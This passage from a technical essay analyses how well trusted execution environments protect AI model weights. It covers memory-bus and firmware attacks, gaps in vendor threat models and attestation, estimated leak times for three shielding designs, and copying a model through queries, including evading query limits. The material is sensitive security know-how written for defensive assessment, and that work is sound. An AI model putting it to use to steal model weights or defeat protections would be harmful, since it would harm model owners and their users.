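In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another attack through the same internal network. It sends the security coprocessor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The coprocessor's startup checks succeed, but important memory protections are never set up, so the consequences are the same as in the first attack.

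*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which EPYC Milan processors, an older generation, derive their attestation keys. A firmware update can block this attack, but if the secret has already leaked, an attacker can presumably calculate the keys for later firmware versions too.

### What the vendors exclude

Intel and AMD do not promise protection against attacks on the memory bus. Intel said TEE.fail did not change its position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Both companies also responded to DDRop by pointing out that it requires physical access.

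A software update couldn't fully solve the problem. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode (updatable code inside the processor), so the weakness lasts as long as the hardware is in use. Some physical attacks are easier to fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one that is also outside the company's threat model, but AMD released updates for it in December 2025 as an extra precaution.

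The exclusion means that a model company renting servers must trust the cloud operator itself, as well as the operator's ability to keep intruders away from the machines. The company can at least refuse to send secrets to any other machine. Chuang and colleagues report that some TEE users now check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list.

Such a check needs a signed statement from the operator. The essay on permissionless TEEs says that Google's cloud does not provide one for ordinary virtual machines under TDX or SEV-SNP. Its author could run Google's published firmware on a home computer and get a report that looks the same as one from Google's cloud. Microsoft's cloud provides such a statement, but the essay criticises its attestation system as hard to verify independently. Intel has published a standard way for operators to vouch for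 individual processors, but its tools had not been released when the essay appeared.

None of this helps a supplier whose model runs on a bank's servers. A signed statement that the machine is at the bank only confirms that the possible thief has physical access. The vendors therefore exclude the attacker that partial shielding and weight obfuscation are meant to stop.

The bus attacks apply directly to servers. The desktop in Li and colleagues' tests used the older form of SGX, which has stronger memory encryption. On a phone whose TrustZone memory isn't encrypted, a thief who reaches the bus can read the data without a sophisticated attack. But many phones stack the memory on top of the processor, which makes the bus harder to reach.

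### Which design loses most when the TEE fails?

If the TEE fails completely, the thief gets the whole model under all three designs, because the thief can already get everything outside the TEE.

The designs differ in how much data has to leak to defeat them. The table uses Llama 2 7B and an assumed leak rate of 1,000 bytes per second. The last row covers a simple weight obfuscation that shuffles and scales the columns, with four bytes of key per column.

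| Design | Secrets in the TEE | Size | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shielding | All weights, at 16 bits each | 14 GB | 162 days |
| Private adapters | Rank-16 adapters on two matrices per block | 17 MB | 4.7 hours |
| Weight obfuscation | Order and scale of every column | 5.4 MB | 1.5 hours |

If the TEE generates all its obfuscation keys from a 32-byte seed, an attacker needs only that seed to undo the obfuscation. A design that puts less in the enclave is therefore more exposed to a slow side channel. This difference disappears if the attack reads memory at full speed or forges attestation, since copying 14 GB of weights then takes seconds or minutes. The attacker may not need all 14 GB either, because a public base model can fill gaps in a partial leak, as it does in the attacks on partial shielding.

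Refreshing the key doesn't limit the damage, because a thief who has recorded one version of the disguised weights and obtains the matching key can recover the original weights. Giving each customer a different key also helps little if they all have the same model, because breaking into one device exposes it.

The financial loss depends on what the company trained. If it only fine-tuned a public model, a thief gains that fine-tuning under any design. A company that trained a model from scratch has much more to lose. It would use full shielding or weight obfuscation, because TEESlice would leave its base model exposed from the start. In a data centre, a broken TEE also reveals users' prompts.

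### Copying a model through its answers

Even with a perfect TEE, an attacker can still copy a model through black-box queries. The number of queries needed depends on whether the attacker wants the exact weights or just similar behaviour. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* gives a figure of about 100 queries per weight for an older method of copying simple classifiers. At that rate, copying a ResNet18 with 11 million weights would take 1.1 billion queries, or about 200 days at TEESlice's speed of 63.81 images per second. The method also needs detailed probabilities, which many protected models do not output.

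An attacker who sees only labels, not probabilities, may in principle still be able to copy a network exactly. A work cited by *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* presents a method that extracts a network's weights from labels alone in polynomial time. The running time therefore does not grow exponentially with the network's size, but it can still be far too long for a large model.

Copying the model's behaviour takes much less effort. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it requires tens of thousands of queries. TEESlice's ResNet18 could answer 50,000 queries in 13 minutes. Even the fully shielded version in SGX, at 7.67 images per second, would need less than two hours, so the enclave's slowness offers little protection against this kind of theft.

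Speed matters more for language models because each answer takes many steps. Fifty thousand answers of 500 tokens each come to 25 million tokens. At its measured speed, the 7-billion-parameter model that Dong and Wang ran under TDX would take 45 days to produce them. Yin and Wang reached 4,104 tokens per second on a confidential GPU, with a larger model and 128 requests at a time. At that speed, the same number of tokens would take 1.7 hours. Fifty thousand answers may be too few to copy a general chatbot, but they could cover a narrow task well.

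An online service can limit how many queries each account sends and look for suspicious patterns. A thief can spread the queries over several accounts, but this makes the copying slower and easier to detect. On a customer's device, the TEE would have to enforce the limit, and ordinary use may already exceed any limit low enough to hinder copying. For example, a camera that classifies 30 images per second collects 50,000 answers in 28 minutes.

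A query limit also needs a counter that the customer cannot roll back. If the TEE keeps the count in memory with no check for stale data, an attack like DDRop could in principle discard each update and keep the count from rising.
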